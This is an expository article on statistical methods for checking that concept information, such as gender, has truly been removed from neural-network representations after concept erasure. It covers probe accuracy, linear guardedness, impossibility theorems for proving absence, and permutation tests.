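# Statistical testing for the absence of concept information after erasure

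## Probes, erasure and the vocabulary of statistical tests

Concept erasure is a set of machine learning techniques for removing one chosen piece of information, such as a person's gender, from the numbers a model computes internally, while keeping as much other information as possible. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025), a theoretical study of how much other information can survive the removal, gives the example of a company that might use erasure when screening job applications so that a candidate's gender has no effect on hiring. Interpretability researchers instead remove a property from a language model's internal state and look at how the output changes, to learn whether the model relied on that property. Both uses require checking that the information is gone. The evidence is nearly always that a classifier fails to recover the concept, but a classifier can fail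 for several reasons.

### Representations, labels, erasers and probes

A neural network turns each input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into a list of numbers, then turns that list into another, layer by layer. Each of these lists is a representation of the input, and its length is the number of dimensions, d. In the experiments in *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026), which introduces a new erasure method, d ranged from 768 to 5,376.

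Here, a concept is whatever a label records. In Bias in Bios, a dataset of short biographies that much of this research uses, each text has one label for the person's gender and another for their profession. Labels can be crude. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) point out in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* that the race labels in a popular collection of tweets are guesses from dialect, which nobody confirmed with the people who wrote the tweets. An erasure fitted to those labels removes the dialect signal, and a check that uses the same labels tests only for that signal.

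The eraser is a function, fitted on labelled examples, that takes a representation vector and returns an edited one. It usually needs only the vector as input, so it also works on new examples without labels. Replacing every vector with random numbers would erase the concept perfectly, but would also remove all other information. Useful erasers make small edits instead, so some information about the concept may remain.

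A probe is a classifier trained to predict the concept from representations. A linear probe multiplies each of the d numbers in a representation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. A nonlinear probe, typically a small neural network, can also use interactions between the numbers.

### The usual check

Avitan and colleagues followed the now standard procedure. For each concept and language model, they split 12,000 examples into 7,200 for training, 2,400 for validation and 2,400 for testing. They fitted the eraser on the training examples. They then trained a new probe, a two-layer network with 128 hidden units, to predict the concept from the edited vectors, and used the validation examples only to decide when to stop training. They measured the probe's accuracy on the test examples.

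The probe has to be new because some erasers edit the vectors until one particular probe fails, and other probes may still succeed. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), a paper on linear erasure, cites a 2018 finding that freshly trained classifiers could often recover a demographic attribute that adversarial training had supposedly removed.

A probe's accuracy means little unless compared with the chance level, which is the accuracy achievable without using the representation. Chance is 50% for two equally common classes. For gender in the biographies data it is about 56%, according to Simai and colleagues, because one gender is more common. Leakage is the probe's accuracy minus chance, in percentage points. Avitan and colleagues count a concept as "at chance" when the probe's accuracy is within half a point of the most common class's share. They note that this is a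 measurement under a fixed probe protocol and does not guarantee that the concept is unrecoverable.

### Linear guardedness and full independence

"The concept is gone" can mean that nobody can recover it with a certain kind of predictor, or that nobody can recover it at all. The name for the weaker property is guardedness. Write X for the edited representation and Z for the concept label, and let L be a loss, a number that grows as a prediction gets worse. X linearly guards Z, in the definition that Belrose and colleagues use, when the best linear predictor achieves no lower expected loss than the best constant one:

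$$\inf_{W,\,b}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(b + WX,\ Z)\big] \;=\; \inf_{b}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(b,\ Z)\big]$$

Here W is a matrix of weights and b is a fixed offset, and the equation must hold for every nonnegative loss that is convex in the prediction. The paper proves that it does exactly when all classes have the same average vector.

Because accuracy is not a convex loss, a linear rule can predict a concept accurately even from a representation that linearly guards it. Suppose the representation is a single number. In class A it equals −1 nine times in ten and +9 otherwise; in class B it equals +1 nine times in ten and −9 otherwise. Both classes average zero, so the representation linearly guards the class, yet the rule "negative means A" is right 90% of the time. A linear probe trained in the ordinary way, by minimising a convex loss on plenty of data, would end up close to a constant guess and miss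 the rule. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, make a related point with a model that always gives the correct label a probability slightly above one half. Its accuracy is perfect, but its loss is almost as high as if it gave both labels equal probability. They therefore add a second definition based on accuracy, which is what the usual check measures. Under this definition, the best predictor in the family must beat the constant guess by less than some small amount ε.

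Full independence, the stronger property, holds when the edited vectors have the same distribution whatever the value of the concept. No predictor, linear or otherwise, can then do better than a constant. Equivalently, the mutual information between vector and label is zero, meaning that seeing the vector does not reduce uncertainty about the label. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* uses this as its definition of perfect erasure, and Simai and colleagues set it as the target for their method.

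The two properties differ in a two-dimensional example where each quadrant of a plane contains one cluster of points and diagonally opposite clusters share a label. If the clusters are equal, compact and placed symmetrically, the points with each label have their mean at the centre. The position therefore linearly guards the label, and no linear predictor achieves a lower convex loss than a constant guess. Accuracy again differs from loss, since a straight line that separates one cluster from the other three classifies 75% of the points correctly, against 50% by chance. The sign of the product of the two coordinates always determines the label.

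Both definitions concern the population that examples come from, but an experimenter has only a sample. Ravfogel and colleagues define a separate "empirical" guardedness for a finite dataset and leave open how much it guarantees about the population.

### What a statistical test does

Statistical tests use a sample to draw conclusions about a population. A test begins with a null hypothesis, a specific claim that the data may contradict. For a probe on balanced classes, the null hypothesis is usually that its true accuracy (its accuracy over the whole population) is exactly 50%.

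The p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from the null hypothesis as the observed one, assuming the null hypothesis is true. By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05. People often misread large p-values. A p-value of 0.30 means that results at least this far from the null hypothesis would occur about 30% of the time if it were true. They might occur nearly as often if it were slightly false, so the p-value does not establish that the null hypothesis is true. Nor does it mean that the null hypothesis has a 30% chance of being true.

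A false alarm, or type I error, is the rejection of a true null hypothesis, so the researcher reports leakage from a clean representation. A miss, or type II error, is the failure to reject a false null hypothesis, so a leaky eraser passes. The 0.05 threshold holds the false alarm rate at 5% but does not fix the miss rate, which depends on the amount of data and the size of the leakage. The power of a test is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size when the effect is there, so a test with 80% power against two points of leakage will miss leakage of that size one time in five. Misses are the main concern when claiming absence, so the conventional threshold is a poor guide for such claims.

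A confidence interval gives a range instead of a reject-or-not verdict. If 95% intervals were computed from many fresh samples, about 95% of them would contain the true value, though any single interval either contains it or does not. The width of the interval is useful here because it shows how much leakage the data have not ruled out. For example, an interval from 49% to 53% includes 50% but does not rule out three points of leakage.

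### Three gaps between an accuracy and what is left

All of this vocabulary applies to the accuracy of one trained probe. The question about erasure concerns the best predictor that could exist, which theorists call the Bayes classifier: for each vector it picks the label that is most likely given that vector. Let c be the chance level, â the accuracy on the test set, a(f) the true accuracy of the trained probe f, a(F) the best accuracy that any member of the probe's family F could reach, and a* the accuracy of the Bayes classifier. The true leakage then splits as follows:

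$$a^* - c \;=\; \underbrace{(\hat a - c)}_{\text{reported leakage}} + \underbrace{(a(f) - \hat a)}_{\text{sampling gap}} + \underbrace{(a(F) - a(f))}_{\text{training gap}} + \underbrace{(a^* - a(F))}_{\text{family gap}}$$

The sampling gap arises because the test set is finite. It can be positive or negative, and it shrinks as the test set grows, but selection can bias it. Avitan and colleagues score every step of an iterative erasure on the test examples. Among the steps that do acceptable damage to other information, they report the one that scores closest to chance, and its score may be that close partly by luck.

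The training gap is never negative. A probe trained on 7,200 examples in several thousand dimensions may fall well short of the best probe of the same type. Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, studied linear probes on 169 image models and found that the largest source of error in recent models was the probe's finite training data. For one model, a linear probe reached 76% accuracy with the full training set and 37% with three examples per class. The vectors and the family of probes were the same, so an experimenter with only the small training set would have badly underestimated what the vectors contain.

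The family gap is the information that even the best probe in a family cannot use. In the four-cluster example above, a straight line classifies at most 75% of points correctly, while the sign of the product classifies them all correctly. The gap also appears after real erasures. LEACE provably prevents linear predictors from recovering the concept on the distribution it is fitted to, but when Avitan and colleagues applied it, their nonlinear probe still scored about 19 points above chance on average across 13 language models and three concepts.

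According to *On the Use of the Kantorovich-Rubinstein Distance for Dimensionality Reduction* (2023), theory can bound the probe's training gap (called the estimation error in textbooks), but the family gap (the approximation error) is difficult to estimate even under helpful assumptions. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) restates the classical result that a richer family narrows the family gap but may widen the training gap, because its best member is harder to find with limited data. Dubois and colleagues add that this trade-off does not always hold in practice. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) cites a theorem that every learning algorithm, however clever, approaches the Bayes classifier arbitrarily slowly on some distribution.

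Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) show in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that a probe's loss gives only a lower bound on the information in a representation. They conclude that experimenters should always use the best-performing probe available, however complicated, because it gives the tightest bound. Their advice went against a common preference for simple probes, but it seems clearly right for checking an erasure, because a weak probe makes any eraser look effective.

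The methods in the coming sections differ in which gaps they close. Shuffled-label tests, confidence intervals and equivalence tests all address the sampling gap, but their results can be very precise even when the probe is badly trained. Adding a signal of known strength to the data and checking that the probe finds it gives some evidence about the training gap. A proof of linear guardedness closes both the sampling and training gaps for linear predictors judged by a convex loss (though not by accuracy), provided its conditions hold in the population, but it does not narrow the family gap. Direct tests of independence don't use a probe, but they can also miss remaining information. Only an upper bound on the performance of every classifier covers all three gaps, and such bounds require strong assumptions or a lot of data.

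### A running example

The following small example recurs throughout. An eraser has edited a set of 768-dimensional vectors to remove a concept with two equally common values. A researcher trains a new probe on the edited training vectors and tests it on 2,400 held-out examples. The probe classifies 1,224 of them correctly, or 51.0%.

Random guessing would get 1,200 right on average, so the probe is 24 examples ahead. The half-point rule of Avitan and colleagues allows 12 examples either way, so by that rule this eraser has not quite reached chance. The 51.0% accuracy is compatible with three possibilities. The vectors might contain nothing about the concept, with the extra 24 down to luck. They might contain a faint trace that this probe has found in full. Or they might still determine the concept completely, in a form that a probe of this type, or one trained on this much data, does not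 pick up.

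## Why data can show that information is present but not, unaided, that it is absent

The probe in the running example classified 1,224 of 2,400 test examples correctly. Suppose a second probe, trained on the same edited vectors, had classified 1,320 correctly, or 55%. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent observations is likely to fall from its true value, then gives 95% confidence that this probe's true accuracy is at least 52.5%. This holds for any distribution of the vectors, as long as the test examples are independent draws from the population and the researcher fixed the probe before looking at them. The Bayes classifier is at least as accurate as any probe, so a*, the best accuracy any classifier could reach, is also at least 52.5%, with the same confidence.

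One successful probe is therefore enough to show presence. Absence is a claim about the maximum accuracy over all possible classifiers, and the failure of one is little evidence about the others. In the running example, the same inequality puts the first probe's accuracy at 48.5% or more, which is useless as a bound on a* because a constant guess already reaches 50%. The researcher knows only that a* lies between 50% and 100%, which was clear before the experiment. Without assumptions about the population, no procedure can lower the upper end of that range, even one that trains no probe.

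### Ten billion cells

Cutting ten of the 768 coordinates into ten slices each divides the space into K = 10<sup>10</sup> cells. Suppose that all the cells are equally likely, and consider two populations. In population A, a separate fair coin flip decides the label of every vector, so the representation contains nothing about the concept and a* is 50%. In population B, one fair coin flip per cell, made in advance, decides the label of every vector in that cell, so the representation determines the concept completely and a* is 100%.

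A researcher draws n = 10,000 labelled examples from one of the two. The expected number of pairs that share a cell is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2K} \approx \frac{10^8}{2\times 10^{10}} = 0.005,$$

so the chance that any two examples share a cell is about 0.5%. When no two do, every label in the sample comes from its own fair coin in both populations, and the samples have exactly the same distribution. Now take any procedure that ends in a verdict of "absent" or "not shown", however many probes it trains along the way. Averaged over the possible tables,

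$$P_B(\text{absent}) \;\ge\; P_B(\text{absent, no repeat}) \;=\; P_A(\text{absent, no repeat}) \;\ge\; P_A(\text{absent}) - 0.005.$$

A procedure that correctly declares absence 95% of the time in population A will therefore, on average over tables, also declare absence at least 94.5% of the time in population B, where the concept is fully recoverable. It follows that for at least 89% of tables, the procedure wrongly declares absence more than half the time.

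The same argument applies to upper confidence bounds. A bound that holds with 95% confidence for every population must equal 100% at least 95% of the time in population B, and therefore at least 94.5% of the time in population A. The bound is thus nearly always useless on a perfectly clean representation. Estimating a* without any guarantee is also unreliable, because its true value is 50% in A and 100% in B but the data look alike. Any estimate is therefore off by an average of about 25 points or more in at least one of the two populations.

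More data helps distinguish this particular pair of populations. With a million examples, about 50 pairs would share a cell. The labels within every pair would agree in population B, but in population A all 50 pairs would agree in only about one sample in 10<sup>15</sup>. With a table of 10<sup>14</sup> cells, however, the chance that even one pair shares a cell is again only 0.5%. Much larger tables are possible, since the signs of 768 coordinates alone distinguish about 10<sup>231</sup> cells.

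### What Donoho and Antos, Devroye and Györfi proved

The statistical literature on this one-sidedness goes back at least to Donoho's *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* (1988). A functional is a number computed from a whole distribution, such as its number of modes (peaks). Donoho showed that for many functionals, a confidence interval generally can't have both a useful lower bound and a useful upper bound without assumptions about the distribution, though it can have one of them. For example, a statistician can say with 95% confidence that a distribution has at least three modes, but not that it has at most three, because a distribution with thousands of tiny extra peaks would produce practically the same data.

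Donoho's method computes a lower bound on the functional. It first collects every distribution close enough to the observed data to be plausible. With 10,000 one-dimensional observations, for example, these could be all the distributions whose cumulative curve stays within 1.4 percentage points of the observed one. This collection contains the true distribution with 95% confidence. The method then finds the smallest value the functional takes in the collection. If the true distribution is in the collection, the true value is at least that large. The largest value in the collection would likewise be a valid upper bound, but it would usually equal the largest value the functional can take for any distribution.

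The lower half of this result applies directly to a*. The upper half needs more care, because a peak and a concept signal can go undetected for different reasons. Extra peaks can occupy a tiny share of the probability. A change that small can't affect best accuracy much, since moving 1% of the probability changes a* by at most one percentage point. The signal in population B goes undetected because it is spread thinly over the whole space, with one bit in each of ten billion places.

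The quantity that matters for erasure is the Bayes error, which is the error rate of the Bayes classifier, or 1 − a*. In *Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation*, Antos, Devroye and Györfi (1999) prove a limit on how well it can be estimated. For any sequence of estimators, one for each sample size n, and any sequence of positive numbers a<sub>n</sub> that shrinks to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution on which the estimator's expected error is at least a<sub>n</sub> for infinitely many n. If a<sub>n</sub> = 1/log<sub>10</sub>(n), for example, this lower bound does not fall to one percentage point until n reaches 10<sup>100</sup>.

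The previous section's theorem on arbitrarily slow learning algorithms left open whether one could measure how much information remains without building the classifier that extracts it. Antos and colleagues rule this out even for vectors that take only countably many values, so the problem does not come from continuous representations.

Neither result rules out a test whose verdicts are eventually correct. Devroye and Lugosi (2002) point out that a property can be testable under one definition and untestable under another. They show, in contrast with Donoho's result, that a rule can decide whether a distribution has a single mode if its verdicts need only be correct in the long run. Such a rule is of little help to someone about to release an edited representation, because it does not indicate when its verdicts have become reliable.

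### Mutual information runs into two different limits

Full independence means zero mutual information, but an estimate near zero does not show that the true value is near zero. Pichler, Piantanida and Koliander (2020), in *On the Estimation of Information Measures of Continuous Distributions*, prove that without assumptions about the distribution, no estimate of mutual information between continuous variables comes with a confidence bound. In their construction, two variables are independent except with a tiny probability, say one in a million, when the second is a nearly exact copy of the first. A sample of 10,000 misses this event 99% of the time, yet the mutual information can be arbitrarily large, because the copy can be arbitrarily precise.

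This does not quite cover erasure. A concept with two values carries at most one bit of information, so an event with probability one in a million can leak at most about a millionth of a bit. The table of cells does cover erasure, because the mutual information is zero in population A and one bit in population B.

The other well-known result, in the opposite direction, limits how large a lower bound on mutual information can be. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2020) consider lower bounds that hold with 99% confidence for every distribution. They prove that with N ≥ 50 samples, such a bound is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats at least 96% of the time (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Their proof also relies on samples without repeats. They replace the distribution with one that has far fewer possible outcomes, and therefore less information, but that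 cannot be distinguished from the original using the sample.

With 10,000 samples, the ceiling on provable mutual information is 23.4 nats, or about 34 bits. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to show that two images share hundreds of bits, but it does not matter for erasure, because a concept with two values carries at most 0.69 nats and one with a thousand values at most 6.9. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* cites McAllester and Stratos for the difficulty of estimating mutual information from finite samples. That is fair as a general remark, but their theorem limits how much information one can prove is present, and the difficulty for erasure is proving that information is absent.

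### Assumptions that restore an upper bound

Every way around the impossibility relies on something other than the data to exclude populations like B. The most common is to restrict the family of probes. Suppose the researcher fixes a list of a million classifiers in advance and scores them all on the 2,400 test examples. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each and adding up the chances of failure gives 95% confidence that no classifier's true accuracy exceeds its test accuracy by more than 5.9 points. If the best of them scored 51.0%, then with the same confidence none has a true accuracy above 56.9%. This bounds a(F), the best accuracy in the family, but does not bound a*.

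There are infinitely many linear rules, but their flexibility is limited, so a similar, though much weaker, bound exists. In 768 dimensions, the standard version is vacuous at 2,400 examples and still allows about 8 points at a million.

A second option is to assume a finite set of possible representations, as *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* does. The justification is that a language has finitely many words, so word embeddings (one fixed vector per word) take finitely many values. This works well for word embeddings. With 50,000 equally common words and five million labelled examples, each vector appears about 100 times, and the researcher can look at how its labels split. But finiteness alone is not enough. The ten billion cells are also finite, and so is the set of all 768-dimensional vectors that a computer can store in 16-bit numbers, which has about 10<sup>3699</sup>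 members. The assumption helps only when the number of possible vectors is small compared with the sample, and for vectors computed from whole sentences that number is far too large.

The third assumption is smoothness. In population B, the probability of a label jumps between 0 and 1 from one cell to the next. A Lipschitz condition, which caps how fast a function can change with distance, rules this out if the cap is low enough. Devroye, Schäfer and colleagues (2003), in *The estimation problem of minimum mean squared error*, study a closely related problem, estimating the smallest squared error that any predictor can achieve. They find that no estimate converges quickly for all distributions, and discuss two estimators for when the average outcome is a Lipschitz function of the input.

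Pichler and colleagues obtain a two-sided confidence bound for entropy, from which one can compute mutual information, when the density has a known Lipschitz constant and lies in a known bounded region. Both conditions are necessary. Their method divides each of the K coordinates into M bins, and one term in the error bound is log(1 + (M<sup>K</sup> − 1)/N). In 768 dimensions, with only two bins per coordinate and a million samples, this term alone exceeds 500 nats, while the information at stake is about 0.69 nats. They describe the theorem as a proof of concept, and the bound is too loose to be useful for representations of this size.

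They also note, following Donoho, that such assumptions bring in information from outside the sample and that no data can test them. A researcher who assumes smoothness to show absence is therefore assuming part of the claim. Adding random noise to the vectors removes the need for this assumption, because the noise guarantees a degree of smoothness that the researcher knows exactly. The section on upper bounds that hold for every classifier covers noise and deliberate compression of the representation.

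### The linear case reduces to a difference of means

Assuming that the predictors are linear is especially useful because *LEACE* proves that a representation linearly guards a concept exactly when every class has the same mean vector. A claim about infinitely many linear probes therefore reduces to a claim about the d coordinates of the class means.

If the class means are equal, no linear predictor b + WX does better than the best constant guess. The loss is convex, so the average loss within each class is at least the loss at that class's average prediction, which is b + W times the class mean. With equal means, this average prediction is the same vector for every class, so always guessing that vector does at least as well as the predictor.

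For the converse, suppose that no linear predictor beats the constant guess on cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. With two balanced classes, the best constant guess gives each label probability ½. Write Z = 1 for one class and 0 for the other, with means μ<sub>1</sub> and μ<sub>0</sub>. Starting from zero weights, the slope of the expected loss as the weights change is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tfrac12 - Z)\,X\big] \;=\; \tfrac14\,(\mu_0 - \mu_1).$$

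The slope must be zero at an optimum, so the means are equal. If the means differed, shifting the weights slightly in the direction of μ<sub>1</sub> − μ<sub>0</sub> would lower the loss, and a linear probe with enough data would find that direction. Belrose and colleagues add a third equivalent condition, that every coordinate of X has zero covariance with the label. In the balanced case, each covariance is a quarter of the difference between the class means in that coordinate.

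Testing for the absence of linear information thus means testing whether a 768-dimensional difference of means is zero. This is a much more ordinary statistical problem, and tests for it exist (see the section on testing independence directly), but they still need an assumption about the distribution. Romano and Wolf (2000), in *Finite Sample Nonparametric Inference and Large Sample Efficiency*, recall a proof by Bahadur and Savage that no bounded confidence interval for a mean is valid for every distribution. For example, a coordinate could always be 0 in one class, and in the other be 0 except for one time in a million, when it equals a million. The means are then 0 and 1, but a sample of 5,000 from the second class contains only zeros 99.5% of the time.

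A known limit on the size of the coordinates removes this problem, and neural networks often have such a limit built in. Belrose and colleagues, for example, erase concepts from language models immediately after a normalisation step that rescales every vector to a standard size.

A more practical difficulty is that LEACE equalises the class means of the examples it is fitted on, while guardedness concerns the population. Suppose each class is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in every direction, and the class means are far apart before erasure. With 7,200 balanced examples, the estimated difference of means is off by about 0.024 in a typical coordinate. LEACE removes the one direction it estimated, but the errors in the other 767 directions leave the true class means about 0.65 standard deviations apart. The best linear rule for the population would then be right about 63% of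 the time, even though the means on the fitting data are equal. Getting that accuracy below 51% would take about 1.2 million fitting examples. These numbers are only a guide because real representations are less tidy, but the gap between equal sample means and equal population means grows with the number of dimensions.

The theorem also covers only a single linear step. Belrose and colleagues note that a second classifier can sometimes recover the erased concept from the output probabilities of a trained linear classifier with several output classes.

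### Do the unfindable signals matter?

Population B is arguably harmless, because an adversary trying to recover the concept faces the same ten billion cells as the researcher. With 10,000 labelled examples, the adversary has seen one cell in a million and will classify new vectors with 50.00005% accuracy. Reaching 75% would take about seven billion examples. A researcher who knew the cell boundaries could detect the signal with about 450,000 examples, which would contain around ten pairs from shared cells, all with matching labels. For tables of random labels, detecting the signal therefore takes far fewer examples than exploiting it, and it seems reasonable not to worry about such tables.

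The objection is much weaker when the adversary has more than data. An adversary who has the table can classify every vector correctly. Belrose and colleagues similarly note in a footnote that a representation could encode the concept cryptographically, so that extracting it would be intractable under standard computational assumptions. An adversary with the key could extract it easily.

A signal can escape the usual check even if it has more structure than a random table. Suppose that the signs of the 768 coordinates behave like independent coin flips, and that the label is the sign of the product of ten of them. (The four-cluster example in the previous section was the same problem with two coordinates.) No group of nine or fewer coordinates has any relation to the label, and there are about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> ways to choose ten. A two-layer network trained in the ordinary way on 7,200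 examples would almost certainly stay at chance. But if each sign is written as 0 or 1, the label becomes a sum of some of these digits in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. The right digits can then be found by solving linear equations with 768 unknowns. Roughly 800 labelled examples are enough to solve them exactly, so the researcher's data would already contain the answer that the trained network missed.

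It would be odd for a language model to store gender in a product of ten signs, but milder versions of the problem do occur. In the experiments by Avitan and colleagues, nonlinear probes recovered concepts after LEACE. Belrose and colleagues describe earlier attempts to erase concepts nonlinearly using a kernel, a function that implicitly maps vectors into a richer space. An eraser fitted with one kernel did not work well against others. Fitting an eraser against one family of predictors does not ensure that it removes information that only other families can use. Belrose and colleagues also leave open whether a network that continues training under such an eraser would learn to get around it by encoding the concept nonlinearly.

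A claim of absence need not cover every conceivable classifier, provided that it specifies the adversary's data, computing power and prior knowledge. Specifying these is hard, because the adversary may work years later with better methods than the researcher's. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no tractable edit can protect a concept from general nonlinear adversaries while preserving the rest of the representation, unless the researcher knows in detail the process that generated the data. They suggest that if this process is a known algorithm, the researcher could cut the links through which the concept influences the representation. The evidence for absence would then come from knowing how the vectors were produced, rather than from inference from a sample.

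## Testing a probe against shuffled labels

Researchers rarely know in that much detail how a model produced its vectors, so in practice they start from a probe's score. The probe in the running example classified 24 more test examples correctly than random guessing would on average. A permutation test estimates how often luck alone would produce a margin that large. The researcher shuffles the labels to break any link with the vectors, reruns the experiment, repeats this many times, and compares the real score with the shuffled ones.

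### The procedure

Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, describe this as a test of whether a classifier has found real class structure in the data. For a probe, the steps are:

1. Train the probe on the real labels and record its test accuracy, a<sub>0</sub>.
2. Shuffle the labels of all the examples, so that each vector gets a label that belonged to a randomly chosen example.
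3. Train a new probe from scratch on the shuffled training labels, with the same settings, and score it on the shuffled test labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B shuffled accuracies, a<sub>1</sub> to a<sub>B</sub>.
5. Compute the p-value:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\,b : a_b \ge a_0\,\}}{1 + B}$$

If 163 out of 999 shuffled runs scored at least as well as the real one, p would be 164/1000, or 0.164.

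If the vectors contain nothing about the concept and the examples are independent draws from the population, then every way of distributing the same labels among the vectors is equally likely. This property, called exchangeability, makes the test valid. The real accuracy is equally likely to rank anywhere among the B + 1 accuracies, so it lands in the top 5% at most 5% of the time. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution or the type of probe.

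The 1 in the numerator counts the real labelling, which is one of the possible labellings. Many researchers leave it out and report the plain proportion of shuffled runs that did at least as well as the real one. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that this produces too many false alarms. When there is no signal, the number of shuffled runs that match or beat the real score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to B. With 20 shuffles, the plain proportion is therefore 0.05 or less in two cases out of 21, or 9.5% of the time. The problem grows with the number of tests. In Phipson and Smyth's example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero even if none had any effect. An erasure study with 13 models and three concepts runs 39 tests, and with 20 shuffles each it would report about two p-values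 of zero even if no concept information remained.

With B shuffles, the corrected p-value cannot fall below 1/(1 + B), its value when no shuffled run matches the real one. Ten shuffles give a minimum of 0.09, so the test can never reject at the 0.05 level and every eraser passes, no matter how much concept information it leaves behind. Phipson and Smyth note that using few shuffles only reduces the test's power, provided the p-value is exact. That loss doesn't undermine a significant result, but it helps a researcher who hopes to show absence, so readers should check the number of shuffles before giving weight to a large p-value.

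### What a large p-value depends on

Even with many shuffles, the p-value depends heavily on the size of the test set. Golland and Fischl (2003), in *Permutation Tests for Classification*, compared the thickness of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, in 50 people with Alzheimer's-type dementia and 50 healthy people of similar age. They trained linear classifiers on 40 brain scans and tested them on 10, 20 or 40 others. The average error stayed between 29% and 30%, but the p-value was 0.17 with 10 test scans, 0.05 with 20 and 0.007 with 40. A researcher who tested only 10 scans and concluded that cortical thickness carries no information about the disease would have been wrong.

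A poor classifier can have a small p-value, so the p-value does not measure leakage. In *Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests*, Arias, Arratia and Duarte-López (2017) ran eight types of classifier on 65 two-class datasets. In 182 of their 2,331 experiments, the p-value was 0.045 or less even though the F-score, which rates classification quality from 0 to 1, was below 0.5.

The type of probe also matters. Golland and Fischl define the null hypothesis as the chosen family of classifiers being unable to reliably learn to predict the labels, while Arias and colleagues define it as full independence between data and labels. Shuffling simulates full independence, so a small p-value is evidence against independence. But a large p-value is also expected if the vectors contain the concept in a form that the probe can't learn, as with a linear probe in the four-cluster example from the first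 section.

Ojala and Garriga's second test can help identify this kind of signal once a stronger probe has found something. It shuffles the values of each coordinate separately within each class. In the four-cluster example, class A occupies the top-right and bottom-left quadrants. After the shuffle, the points of both classes are spread equally across all four quadrants. A nonlinear probe that was right every time drops to 50% accuracy, which shows that it relied on a combination of coordinates.

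### Shuffling the whole experiment

Retraining the probe hundreds of times can take a lot of compute. In a version of the test that needs less compute, the researcher trains the probe once on the real labels, then shuffles only the test labels and rescores the same probe. Yao and Domke (2023) do this in *Discriminative Calibration*, where they use a classifier to check the output of statistical software and shuffle the validation labels without retraining.

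Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, point out that shuffling only the test labels tests whether one particular trained classifier does better than chance, while shuffling all the labels and retraining tests whether it is possible to learn any classifier that does. They prefer retraining because the whole calculation that produced the score should be repeated for each shuffle. They have no formal proof that it is better, and expect the difference to be negligible in large samples for the simple setting they study.

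Their expectation seems right if the examples are independent and the researcher trains a single probe. With no signal, no probe can be expected to predict the test labels better than chance, so both versions produce nearly the same spread of scores. But an erasure claim is about the vectors, and shuffling only the test labels can be badly misleading about them. If a probe always guesses the same class, its score does not change when the test labels are shuffled, so every shuffled run ties with the real one. The p-value is then exactly 1, the most reassuring result possible, even if the vectors still contain the concept.

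The versions also give different results when the researcher makes choices during the experiment. Suppose the vectors are clean, and the researcher trains 20 different probes and reports the one with the best score on the 2,400 test examples. If the probes make unrelated errors, the best will score about 51.9% on average. Shuffling the test labels for that probe alone would give p ≤ 0.05 about 64% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. To fix this, the researcher must also train 20 probes in each shuffled run and keep the best score. Each shuffled run must also repeat any tuning or early stopping on validation examples, with the validation labels shuffled too.

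With cross-validation, which splits the data into several parts and tests on each in turn, the labels can be shuffled once across the whole dataset before splitting or independently for each part. *MVPA permutation schemes*, a paper on brain imaging, compares the two methods. Shuffling the whole dataset once preserves more of its real structure.

### When the eraser has seen the labels

Exchangeability fails if the researcher fits the eraser on the same labelled examples that the test uses. The edited vectors then depend on the real labels, so the real and shuffled labellings are no longer equally likely.

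LEACE gives all classes the same average vector on the data it is fitted to. Here is a toy version with one coordinate and eight examples, after an eraser has equalised the class means over all eight:

| | Class A | Class B | Mean of A minus mean of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training half | 3, 1 | −2, 0 | 2 − (−1) = 3 |
| Test half | −1, −3 | 2, 0 | −2 − 1 = −3 |
| All eight | mean 0 | mean 0 | 0 |

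A probe trained on the first half learns that class A has larger values, and puts its threshold at 0.5, midway between the two training means. In the test half, class A has smaller values, so the probe gets only one of the four test examples right.

The reversal happens because the differences have to average to zero over the whole sample. A positive difference in one half requires an equal negative difference in the other, so the direction the probe learns from the training half is exactly the wrong one for the test half. This happens in each coordinate separately, so the effect grows with the number of dimensions. Suppose 9,600 balanced vectors of 768 dimensions are pure noise, and the researcher fits the eraser on all of them before splitting them into 7,200 for training and 2,400 for testing. A simple probe that assigns each vector to the class with the nearer training mean will classify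 only about 31% of the test vectors correctly.

Neuroscientists have seen a milder form of this without any erasure. Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Classification based hypothesis testing in neuroscience*, found that cross-validated accuracy can fall well below chance when samples and effects are small. They explain that if the test examples happen to lie above the overall sample mean, the training examples must lie below it. Etzel (2016), in a blog post of the same title, illustrates this with 12 random examples from each of two classes that barely differ. In one split, which left out four examples of each class for testing, the left-out means fell on the wrong sides and the classifier got only one of the eight test examples right. The reversal happens in some splits of such data because the overall difference between the classes is small. After in-sample erasure that difference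 is exactly zero, so the reversal happens in every split that keeps the classes in proportion.

Datasets balanced by design can have the same problem. Suppose a collection of true and false statements contains ten about Peru, five true and five false. If four of the true ones and two of the false ones are in the training set, a probe may learn that statements about Peru tend to be true. The test set then contains one true statement about Peru and three false ones, so a probe that relies on this pattern gets three of the four wrong.

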